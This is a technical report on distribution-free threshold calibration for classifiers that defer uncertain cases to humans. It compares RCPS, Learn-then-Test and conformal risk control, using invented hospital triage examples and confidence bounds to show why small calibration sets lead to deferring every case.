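# Risk-controlled deferral to humans, and why small calibration sets make it defer every case

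## Classifiers that hand uncertain cases to a human

A selective classifier can decline to answer. For each case, it produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer stands without review; otherwise the case goes to a human. This suits work where mistakes are serious and experts have little time; the usual example is medical diagnosis. How well the system works depends mostly on where the threshold is set.

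Several statistical methods set the threshold from a batch of labelled cases and come with a proven limit on the error rate. The best known are risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS), Learn-then-Test (LTT) and conformal risk control (CRC). Their proofs hold for any number of labels, but with few labels the only rule they can guarantee is often to send every case to the human.

### Clearing cases as low-risk

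Suppose a hospital uses a model only to clear incoming cases as low-risk, so that no doctor looks at them that day. The model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the case is low-risk. The hospital accepts the model's answer if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise defers the case to a doctor. An error is an accepted case that is actually serious. Deferring a low-risk case takes up a doctor's time but does not count as an error.

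Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study a problem with the same structure in content moderation and document filtering, where the serious mistake is letting a harmful message through. Their systems have no human reviewer, so they block uncertain messages, but the arithmetic is the same as for deferring them to a human.

Here are 20 invented cases, sorted by score.

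| Case | Score | In truth | Case | Score | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | low-risk | 11 | 0.77 | low-risk |
| 2 | 0.96 | low-risk | 12 | 0.74 | serious |
| 3 | 0.94 | serious | 13 | 0.70 | low-risk |
| 4 | 0.92 | low-risk | 14 | 0.66 | low-risk |
| 5 | 0.89 | low-risk | 15 | 0.61 | serious |
| 6 | 0.87 | low-risk | 16 | 0.57 | low-risk |
| 7 | 0.85 | low-risk | 17 | 0.49 | serious |
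| 8 | 0.83 | low-risk | 18 | 0.41 | serious |
| 9 | 0.82 | low-risk | 19 | 0.33 | low-risk |
| 10 | 0.80 | low-risk | 20 | 0.22 | serious |

Four rates describe what a threshold does to these cases. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases that the model handles alone. The selective error is the share of accepted cases that the model gets wrong. The joint error is the share of all cases that are accepted and wrong. The base error rate is the share of cases the model would get wrong if the hospital accepted all of them. Here it equals the share of serious cases, which is 6 of 20, or 30%.

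| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Acceptance rate | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 15 | 3 | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| 0 (accept all) | 20 | 6 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A target error rate is only useful if it is below the classifier's base error rate. A hospital that tolerates 30% error could accept every prediction without a threshold, because the base error rate is no higher than that.

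### Joint error and selective error

The two error rates have the same numerator and different denominators, so one converts into the other:

joint error = selective error × acceptance rate

At a threshold of 0.90, the joint error is 5% of all cases. The model accepts only a fifth of the cases, so its error rate among those is 25%, and one in four of the patients it clears is seriously ill. A model that accepts 4% of cases can be wrong about all of them and still meet a 5% limit on joint error. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about guarantees, where an error budget over all cases must be divided by the accepted share to give a limit on selective error.

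The joint error and the selective error suit different purposes. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) recommend the joint error, which they call "generalized risk", for comparing systems across many thresholds, because it covers every case that arrives. They use the selective error to tell a particular patient how far to trust an accepted answer at a fixed threshold. A hospital manager counting missed illnesses per thousand arrivals needs the joint error, while a patient who has just been sent home, or anyone deciding whether a cleared case can safely go unreviewed, needs the selective error.

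Raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors, so the joint error never rises. The selective error usually falls, but it can rise because a higher threshold also removes correct answers. In the table, going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes six correct answers and no errors, which raises the selective error from 10% to 25%.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

The original papers often use the word "coverage", which has two meanings. In selective classification it means the acceptance rate, while in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, it means the probability that the set contains the true label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses the second meaning, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses both.

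The confusion matters most when a method gives no useful answer. A set that lists every possible label gives the doctor no information but has 100% coverage in the conformal sense, while a classifier that defers every case is just as unhelpful and has 0% coverage in the selective sense. Instead of "coverage" alone, the rest of this report uses "acceptance rate" for the share of cases the model handles alone and "label coverage" for the probability that a set contains the true label.

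### From costs to error limits

C. K. Chow described classifiers that may refuse to decide a case in papers from 1957 and 1970, assuming the probabilities are fully known. Chow's 1970 model assigns a loss to each outcome and minimises the expected loss. If the loss from a missed illness is 20 times the loss from a doctor's review, the classifier should decide a case itself only when the chance of error is below one in 20.

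That rule needs the true chance of error for each case, which a model's score may estimate poorly. Messoudi and Mansar checked one commercial scorer, Jev, whose developer advertises its outputs as calibrated probabilities. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.034 on one moderation dataset and 0.29 on a dataset of scientific documents. The rule also needs numerical penalties for errors and deferrals. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that people can set them, and give the example of choosing a penalty for an autopilot's decision to disengage.

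The alternative is to fix an error limit and accept as many cases as it allows, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed the first systematic theory of this trade-off between error and acceptance in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They assumed that some rule in the learner's family of classifiers labels every case correctly, and asked how many cases the learner could accept without ever making a mistake. If the family is finite, the deferred share shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. If it is infinite, guaranteeing zero error can require deferring every case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which this is true for any learner, even with linear classifiers.

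Geifman and El-Yaniv then dropped the idealised setting. They took an already trained neural network, used its score only to rank cases, and chose a threshold from a separate batch of labelled cases so that the error stayed within a set limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, they guaranteed 1% error and accepted over 78%. They set the CIFAR-10 threshold with about 5,000 labelled images, which is more cases than most hospitals could get a specialist to review.

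### Why a low observed error guarantees nothing

The separate batch, called the calibration set, consists of n labelled cases not used in training. The obvious way to use it is to find the lowest threshold at which the observed selective error stays within the target.

If the 20 cases above are the calibration set and the target selective error is 10%, the lowest threshold that qualifies is 0.77. At that threshold the model accepts 11 cases and gets one wrong, an observed selective error of 9.1%. The hospital can't conclude from this that future patients cleared at 0.77 face a risk below 10%. With 11 accepted cases, the threshold appears to meet the target whenever there is at most one error. If the true selective error were 20%, double the target, the chance of that would still be 0.8¹¹ + 11 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 32%.

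The hospital made the problem worse by looking at up to 20 thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that passed, instead of testing one chosen in advance. Such a search favours thresholds whose observed error is low by chance. In the example, it stopped at case 11, immediately before a serious case that would have raised the observed error to 2 in 12.

More labels make the typical overrun smaller, but the true error can still easily exceed the target because the procedure always pushes the observed error up towards it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, point out that this contradicts no theorem, because a threshold chosen this way never had a guarantee. In their simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the true error exceeded the target in 49–73% of trials.

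Geifman and El-Yaniv's remedy was to compare the target with an upper confidence limit on the error, which the true error rate rarely exceeds, and to allow for the number of thresholds tried. The guarantee requires a margin between the observed rate and that limit, and the margin is wide when the error is estimated from few cases.

### What α and δ promise

The user of such a method chooses two numbers. The target α is the highest acceptable error rate, which for the hospital means selective error. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that the calibration set misleads the method into choosing a threshold whose true error is above α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, write the requirement as

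P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold and R(λ̂) its true error rate on future cases.

The probability is over possible calibration sets. Suppose α = 5% and δ = 10%, and many hospitals use the same model on the same kind of patients, but each draws its own calibration set and chooses its own threshold. In at least 90% of them, the true selective error is 5% or less. In the others it may be higher, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much higher. A real hospital calibrates once and does not find out which group it is in.

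Some methods guarantee only that the error is at most α on average over calibration sets and future cases. *LEC* (2025) does this for selective error, and CRC's guarantee is also an average, while RCPS and LTT limit the probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error above α to at most δ. Suppose α is 5%, and half the hospitals end up with a selective error of 2% and half with 8%. The average guarantee holds because the mean is 5%, but half the hospitals are over the limit. Now suppose nine in ten hospitals have an error of 4% and the tenth has 40%. This satisfies the guarantee with δ = 10%, but the average is 7.6%. Neither guarantee implies the other, but for a hospital that will calibrate only once, the one with δ is closer to what it wants to know.

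When the calibration set is small, label coverage can fall well below its average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of label coverage across calibration sets for standard conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 20 cases, the same formula gives an average just above 90%, which meets the target, but coverage is below 90% for about 39% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 7%.

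Both kinds of guarantee assume that the calibration cases resemble the future ones. The usual assumption is that all cases are independent draws from one population. Many results for averages need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive, even though each draw changes what is left. Calibrating on one hospital's patients and deploying at another violates both assumptions, as does labelling only the cases that a doctor found interesting. Zhou and Wang simulated the first problem by calibrating on some groups and testing on others. With α and δ both at 10%, a method that never exceeded the risk limit on randomly mixed groups exceeded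 it in 27% of these trials.

A certificate is a threshold issued with the δ guarantee. Sometimes no threshold qualifies, and the method defers every case to a human. Selective error then has no natural value, because there are no accepted cases to divide by. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) leaves the observed rate undefined. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, sets the error to zero, which fits the purpose of the guarantee, because a model can't harm anyone by clearing them if it clears no one. Under that convention, full deferral never counts as a failure, so a procedure that deferred every case without using its data would satisfy the guarantee for any α and δ. Users therefore also need to know the firing probability, which is the chance, over calibration draws, that the procedure issues a certificate.

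## How the three methods choose a threshold

RCPS, LTT and CRC all take a trained model, a calibration set and an adjustable setting λ, and choose the least cautious λ that the calibration data can justify. For the hospital, λ is the score threshold for clearing a patient. At its highest value, λ_max, the threshold lies above every possible score, so every case goes to a doctor. None of the methods requires the model to be accurate or its scores to be true probabilities, and a poor model only leads to more deferrals.

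RCPS and LTT use an upper confidence bound or an equivalent p-value. The bound is a number calculated from the calibration set that is at least as large as the true error rate with probability 1 − δ or more. Several formulas give such a bound, and both methods work with any valid one. CRC doesn't need a bound because its guarantee holds only on average.

### RCPS: lower the threshold until the bound reaches α

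Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues designed RCPS for models that return a set of possible answers (*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, 2021). In their opening example, a model takes an MRI scan and returns a set of diagnoses. The loss for leaving out the true diagnosis is 100 if it is a stroke and 0.1 if the scan is normal. The risk R(λ) is the average loss over future cases.

The method makes four assumptions:

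- The calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from one population. The training data may come from elsewhere.
- The sets are nested, so raising λ can add labels to a set but never remove any.
- The loss never rises when a set grows.
- Some setting λ_max has zero risk, usually because its sets contain every label.

The procedure starts at λ_max and lowers λ for as long as the upper confidence bound, R̂⁺(λ), stays below α. It stops the first time the bound fails to do so. As a formula, the chosen setting is

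λ̂ = inf{λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ}

The condition on every larger λ′ excludes a setting if any larger setting fails, even if the smaller one's own bound passes. As in the previous section, the guarantee is that R(λ̂) is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets.

Although the procedure examines many settings, and the bound at each can be wrong with probability δ, the chance of choosing an unsafe setting is still at most δ, because the true risk can only fall as λ rises. Let λ* be the lowest setting whose true risk is within α. The unsafe settings are then exactly those below λ*. The procedure works downward, so it can reach one of them only by passing λ*, which requires the bound at λ* to be below α. If the risk curve is continuous, the true risk at λ* is exactly α, so a bound below α there is wrong. This is an error at one fixed setting, so its probability is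 at most δ. Bates and colleagues assume continuity for simplicity and note that minor changes remove the need for it.

If the bound is at least α even at λ_max, no λ satisfies the formula. The natural fallback is λ_max, where the risk is zero and so cannot exceed the limit.

### Counting a deferral as zero loss

RCPS returns sets of labels, but the hospital wants a decision to clear or defer. It can get one by treating a deferral as a set that contains both labels. If the score reaches λ, the model returns {low-risk}; otherwise it returns {low-risk, serious} and the case goes to a doctor. The loss is 1 if the patient is seriously ill and the set contains only "low-risk", and 0 otherwise. A deferral never counts as an error, so the average loss is the joint error. These sets and this loss meet all of RCPS's conditions.

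Suppose the calibration set is the 20 invented cases from the previous section, the target joint error is 20% and δ = 10%. With 20 cases, a standard upper bound on the joint error is 10.9% if the model has accepted no errors, 18.1% after one error and 24.5% after two. Going down the list, the model accepts its first error at case 3 and its second at case 12. RCPS therefore clears only the first 11 cases, because accepting case 12 would push the bound above the target.

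This certificate gives a cleared patient very little assurance. If the model keeps accepting 55% of cases, a joint error of 20% allows a selective error of 20/55, or about 36%. That is higher than the base error rate of 30%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that cleared patients are sicker than the average arrival.

### Deferring whenever the set has more than one label

The other way is to let the model build its sets freely and accept a case only if its set contains exactly one label. Even if the sets miss the true label at most 5% of the time, the accepted labels can be wrong more often than that, because the errors are not spread evenly over the sets. In a problem with two labels, a set containing both can never be wrong, so all of the errors fall on the sets with one label or none.

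Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and the prediction sets miss the true label for 50 of them, which meets a 5% limit. The model returns both labels for 800 patients and a single label for 200. All 50 errors are among those 200, so a single label is wrong 25% of the time.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the exact relation for two labels. An empty set is always an error. If ε is the overall rate at which sets miss the true label, then

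error among single-label sets = (ε − P(empty set)) / P(single-label set)

If 20 of the 1,000 patients get an empty set, 780 get both labels and 200 get one, the error rate among single-label sets is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.20, or 15%. Without empty sets, this error rate exceeds ε whenever any set contains both labels. For RCPS, the same argument gives an upper limit on the error rate, with α in place of ε, but the limit is of little use when single-label sets are rare.

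Several earlier papers had proposed accepting single-label sets, but Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that none stated the correct error rate. Some had nearly the right formula but applied it to a threshold set once from a fixed calibration set. The overall miss rate then depends on which calibration examples were drawn, so a correct limit must specify a failure probability as well as a target.

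A hospital can use the formula to estimate the error among the cases it would accept. It does this by counting the empty and single-label sets in a batch of new patients, without knowing their true labels. The estimate becomes noisy when ε is large, because many sets are then empty and few contain a single label.

Deferring by set size also limits how many cases the model can handle. As ε rises, sets shrink from two labels to one and then to none, so the share with exactly one label peaks and then falls. When Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested a simple nearest-neighbour model on a dataset of 1,055 examples, it could answer at most about 40% of cases at any setting.

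### Why RCPS does not cover selective error

Neither way of using RCPS limits the selective error. Applying RCPS directly to the selective error violates its monotonicity assumption, which is that a higher threshold never increases the error. A higher threshold raises the selective error whenever the cases it removes have a lower error rate than the cases that remain, as happened in the 20 cases.

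A model that ranks cases well makes its mistakes mainly at low scores, so raising the threshold removes the most error-prone cases first and the true selective error is monotone. This isn't guaranteed, because a model that is confidently wrong about one rare illness may have its highest error rate at the highest scores. The proof for RCPS then fails as it stands, because it relies on every setting above λ* being safe and every setting below it being unsafe. Safe and unsafe thresholds can alternate if the selective error rises and falls.

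### LTT: test each threshold separately

LTT chooses a threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025. LTT assumes independent draws from one population, as RCPS does, but makes no assumption about how the error changes with the threshold. The steps for selective error are as follows.

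1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the thresholds to test.
2. For each threshold, set up the null hypothesis that its true selective error is above α. Rejecting this hypothesis means declaring the threshold safe.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted cases k and the errors among them e, and calculate a p-value. This is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer among k cases if the true selective error were exactly α.
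4. Apply a rule that limits the chance of rejecting even one true null hypothesis to δ. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.
5. Return all of the thresholds whose hypotheses the rule rejected.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that LTT returns has a selective error of at most α. The guarantee covers all of these thresholds at once, so the hospital may pick any of them, even after seeing how each performs on the calibration set. It would normally pick the lowest, which clears the most patients.

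If the rule rejects nothing, LTT returns an empty list. The theorem still holds, since an empty list contains no unsafe threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the method then abstains from returning a rule. In the hospital, every case then goes to a doctor.

The 20 invented cases produce this result. With a target selective error of 20%, the threshold with the smallest p-value is 0.77, where the model accepts 11 cases and makes one error. Its p-value is 32%, as calculated in the previous section, far above a δ of 10%. So LTT certifies no threshold, although RCPS could certify a joint error of 20% from the same labels.

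### Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing

The result depends heavily on the rule in step 4. The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds N and rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most δ/N. The chances of a false rejection across the N tests then add up to at most δ. The correction works for any testing order and any pattern of errors, but it becomes very strict when N is large.

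Fixed-sequence testing tests thresholds in an order the user chooses in advance, normally from the highest down. It compares each p-value with the full δ and stops at the first p-value above δ. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument resembles the proof for RCPS, but it relies only on the order of the tests, not on the shape of the error curve, so it also applies to selective error.

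The following invented example has 300 calibration cases, with α and δ both at 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed selective error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.392 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.024 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 0.004 |
| 0.60 | 180 | 11 | 6.1% | 0.046 |
| 0.50 | 220 | 20 | 9.1% | 0.38 |

Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.10/5 = 0.02 and certifies only the threshold of 0.70, which accepts 140 cases. Fixed-sequence testing that starts at 0.80 certifies 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 before stopping at 0.50. It therefore uses 0.60, which accepts 180 cases. If it starts at 0.90, it stops at the first test and certifies nothing. The observed error rate at 0.90 is only 5%, but it comes from just 20 accepted cases, so it is weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

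The hospital can't try both starting points and keep the better result, because that would be another search for a favourable outcome. But it can plan in advance to use several and divide δ among them. With starts at 0.90 and 0.80, each p-value has to be at most 0.05. The sequence starting at 0.90 fails at its first test, while the one starting at 0.80 still reaches 0.60. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend several starts when the user doesn't know where the error is lowest, and give about 20 as an example.

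They also compared the rules in a simulation with 5,000 data points and 1,000 settings, in which the true risk was V-shaped and dipped below α only in the middle. Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing both certified some settings with α at 0.2 but none with α at 0.1, although the observed risk was below 0.1 over part of the range. A third approach, a single confidence bound that holds for every setting at once, certified none at either value of α.

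Fixed-sequence testing from the top down is closely related to the RCPS procedure. Bates and colleagues point out that an upper confidence bound and a p-value are equivalent, in that the bound is below α when the p-value is below δ. On a finite list of settings, lowering λ until the bound fails is therefore the same as testing in sequence until a p-value fails. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, also explain the validity of RCPS in terms of multiple hypothesis testing. For deferral, the main practical difference is where the sequence can begin. RCPS can start at λ_max for joint error because every test uses all n calibration cases. Tests of selective error use only the accepted cases, and there are hardly any at the highest thresholds, so a sequence that starts there ends immediately.

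### The ImageNet experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried LTT for selective classification on ImageNet, using the probability of the classifier's most likely label as the score. They calibrated on 5,000 images and checked the result on another 45,000, with a target selective error of 15% and δ = 10%. They tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

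They left out every threshold at which the classifier accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. This avoids the failure at 0.90 in the example above. If the classifier accepts ten images and gets all ten right, the p-value is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, which is too high to pass, so a sequence of tests that started there would end immediately. With 25 images, the first test can pass despite one error. The theorem strictly requires a starting point fixed in advance, and this one depends on the calibration scores, though not on the labels.

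With 1,001 thresholds, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.0001 or less, while fixed-sequence testing allows up to 0.10. For a threshold that accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 images, the observed error must be below roughly 13% for Bonferroni and roughly 14% for fixed-sequence testing, so the choice makes little difference with this many labels. With only a few dozen accepted cases, the p-value may stay above 0.0001 even with no errors.

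Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing was much better than Bonferroni at certifying useful settings across their experiments. The single bound for all settings again performed poorly. They attribute this to the bound solving a harder problem than the task requires.

### CRC: add one worst-case error

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) drops δ and guarantees only that the loss, averaged over calibration sets and future cases, is at most α.

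CRC assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable. The loss on each case must never rise as λ rises, and must never exceed some number B. At λ_max, every case must have a loss of at most α. CRC then chooses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases. The left-hand side is the average over n + 1 cases if the extra case has the worst possible loss. If no λ satisfies the condition, CRC returns λ_max.

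For joint error, B is 1 and the condition becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With the 20 invented cases and a target of 20%, CRC allows three errors, since 4/21 is 19%. The model therefore clears the first 16 cases, compared with 11 under RCPS. With a target of 4%, even a threshold with no errors would give 1/21, or 4.8%, so CRC would defer everything.

The proof first assumes that the loss of the next case is known, so λ can be chosen from all n + 1 cases together. This choice, λ′, is the smallest setting at which the average loss over the n + 1 cases is at most α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. CRC substitutes B for the unknown loss of the next case, so the λ it chooses is at least λ′. A higher λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss at CRC's λ is also at most α.

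CRC also leaves little of its error allowance unused. For independent cases with continuous scores, its expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). The paper "Conformal Risk Control" reports that the gap between the achieved risk and α is of order 1/n for CRC and 1/√n for RCPS and LTT, though this compares methods with different guarantees.

Even when the average error meets a target, individual splits of the data can exceed it, as an experiment on finding polyps in medical images illustrates. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and set a target of 10% for the average share of polyp pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although part of the variation comes from measuring the result on only 781 test images.

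### Why CRC does not cover selective error

Joint error suits CRC because it is an average over all cases, and raising the threshold never increases the loss on any of them. Selective error is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the threshold.

A limit of α on the selective error can be written as a limit on an average loss. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) gives each accepted error a loss of 1, each accepted correct answer a loss of 0 and each deferred case a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same loss but subtracts α from each value.

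With this loss, the CRC condition becomes (errors + 1)/(accepted cases + 1) ≤ α, but the last step of the proof, that a more cautious λ never does worse, no longer holds. Raising the threshold past an error reduces that case's loss from 1 to α, but raising it past a correct answer increases the loss from 0 to α. The failure can be severe in principle. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example of a non-monotone loss for which the algorithm's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

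*Conformal Risk Control* offers a general repair, which is to replace each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any larger setting. This makes the loss monotone, so the guarantee holds again. For selective error, however, the repair is useless. Every case has a loss of α once the threshold is high enough to defer it, so its repaired loss is at least α at every setting. The left-hand side of the CRC condition is therefore at least (nα + 1)/(n + 1), which is greater than α for any α below 1, so CRC would defer every case, however many labels the hospital collected and however good the model was.

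Later methods do control selective error on average, by changing the algorithm or accepting a correction to the target. Angelopoulos's 2026 paper and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) both present such methods. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) presents one that works for any loss on a finite list of settings.

### The three methods compared

The last row of the table uses the 20 invented cases. The target is 20% for whichever error the method limits, and δ = 10% for RCPS and LTT.

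| | RCPS | LTT | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error it limits when used for deferral | Joint error | Selective error or joint error | Joint error |
| Guarantee | Error at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets | Error at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets | Error at most α on average over calibration sets |
| Must the error fall as the threshold rises? | Yes | No | Yes, for every single case |
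| Assumption about the data | Independent draws from one population | Independent draws from one population | Exchangeable cases |
| Result if nothing passes | λ_max: defer every case | Empty list: defer every case | λ_max: defer every case |
| Cases accepted out of 20 | 11 | 0 | 16 |

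## Why few labels lead to deferring every case

At a target selective error of 20%, LTT certified nothing from the 20 invented cases. At a target of 10%, it could not have certified anything even if the model had been right on all 20. A model that gets 10% of its accepted cases wrong has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting 20 in a row right. This is more than δ = 10%, so 20 correct answers are not enough to rule out a 10% error rate.

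How many labeled cases a method needs depends on the target, the confidence bound, the number of thresholds and the order in which the method tests them. The model's base error rate separately limits the acceptance rate, and adding labels cannot raise that limit.

### Four bounds on the error rate

At a single threshold chosen in advance, the model accepts k calibration cases and gets e of them wrong, so the observed error is r = e/k. An upper confidence bound turns these counts into a limit that the true error exceeds with probability at most δ. The calculation for joint error is the same, except that n, the size of the whole calibration set, replaces k.

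The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

upper limit = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2k))

This bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it adds the same margin whether the observed error is 1% or 50%. The margin is larger than necessary when errors are rare, because outcomes then vary less. The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is 0.25 at an error rate of 50% and only 0.09 at 10%. Bates and colleagues present the bound as an illustration and recommend tighter ones in practice.

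One of these is the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two inequalities and uses whichever gives the smaller p-value:

p = min( exp(−k · h(r, α)), exp(1) · P(Bin(k, α) ≤ e) )

Here Bin(k, α) is the number of errors among k cases if each is wrong with probability α, and h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)). The formula applies when r is below α; otherwise p is 1. The first term comes from a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, and the second is a binomial probability multiplied by about 2.7.

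The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, drops that multiplier:

p = P(Bin(k, α) ≤ e)

The matching upper limit is the error rate at which e errors or fewer would occur with probability δ. The probability of e errors or fewer is the p-value in the LTT steps above. This exact limit applies only to losses of 0 or 1, which is the kind of loss a decision to clear or defer has. Bates and colleagues recommend always using it for such losses. Balaji gives the theoretical reason, which is that no other non-randomised test based on the error count has a better chance of certifying a safe threshold at the same δ.

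The fourth bound treats the test as a series of bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. In this case the hypothesis is that the true error is at least α. Let Lᵢ be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. After each case, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

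1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − α)

where the stake νᵢ is zero or positive and the gambler chooses it before seeing case i. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + νᵢα, and an error multiplies it by 1 − νᵢ(1 − α).

If the true error R is α or more, the average multiplier is 1 − νᵢ(R − α), which is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stakes. This makes the wealth a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The method therefore certifies the threshold if the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 10 when δ = 10%.

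The minus sign in the multiplier is essential. With a plus sign and positive stakes, the gambler would profit from errors, so the wealth would tend to grow when the true error was above α, and large wealth would be evidence that the threshold was unsafe. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas write the multiplier with a plus sign but allow negative stakes, which this test uses.

Zhou and Wang shuffle the accepted cases before betting, because going through them in order of score would break the supermartingale property.

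A fifth bound, based on a normal approximation, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed error rate. When the model has made no errors, both terms are zero, so the upper limit is zero even after a single correct answer. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, this bound sometimes fell short of its stated confidence, especially when the true risk was small and the sample was not large.

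Zhou and Wang compared three of the valid bounds on simulated data with a true error of 10%, 200 cases and δ = 5%. The average upper limit was 18.7% for simple Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for the exact bound. Balaji compared bounds on real data, using scores that predict whether a language model has solved a maths problem correctly. Across 21 combinations of model and score, with the target set at the model's base error rate, the exact bound accepted 21% of solutions on average, Hoeffding–Bentkus 16% and a betting bound 9%. Neither alternative beat the exact bound in any combination. A hospital that already uses the exact bound would therefore gain nothing by switching to one of these.

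### The fewest cases that can certify a target

The best possible calibration result is no errors. For the exact bound, the p-value is then the chance of k correct answers in a row, (1 − α)ᵏ. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the same, and the two bounds differ only once the model makes a mistake. With r = 0, h equals −ln(1 − α), so the first term of the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula is (1 − α)ᵏ and the second is 2.7 times as large.

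A method can certify the target only if this best possible p-value is at most δ. Solving for k gives the certification floor, which is the smallest number of accepted cases that can ever be enough:

- Exact and Hoeffding–Bentkus: (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ, so k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α))
- Simple Hoeffding: √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) ≤ α, so k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²)
- CRC: B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so n ≥ B/α − 1

With δ = 10% and a maximum loss B of 1, the floors are as follows.

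| Target α | Exact or Hoeffding–Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 116 | 9 |
| 5% | 45 | 461 | 19 |
| 1% | 230 | 11,513 | 99 |

Halving the target roughly doubles the exact floor but quadruples the floor for simple Hoeffding. At a 1% target, a hospital using simple Hoeffding needs 50 times as many cases as one using the exact bound. The failure probability δ matters much less. Reducing it from 10% to 1% only doubles the exact floor, from 22 to 44 at a 10% target. For a small target α, the exact floor is close to ln(1/δ)/α, and with δ = 5% the logarithm is about 3. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites the familiar rule that follows from this: after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

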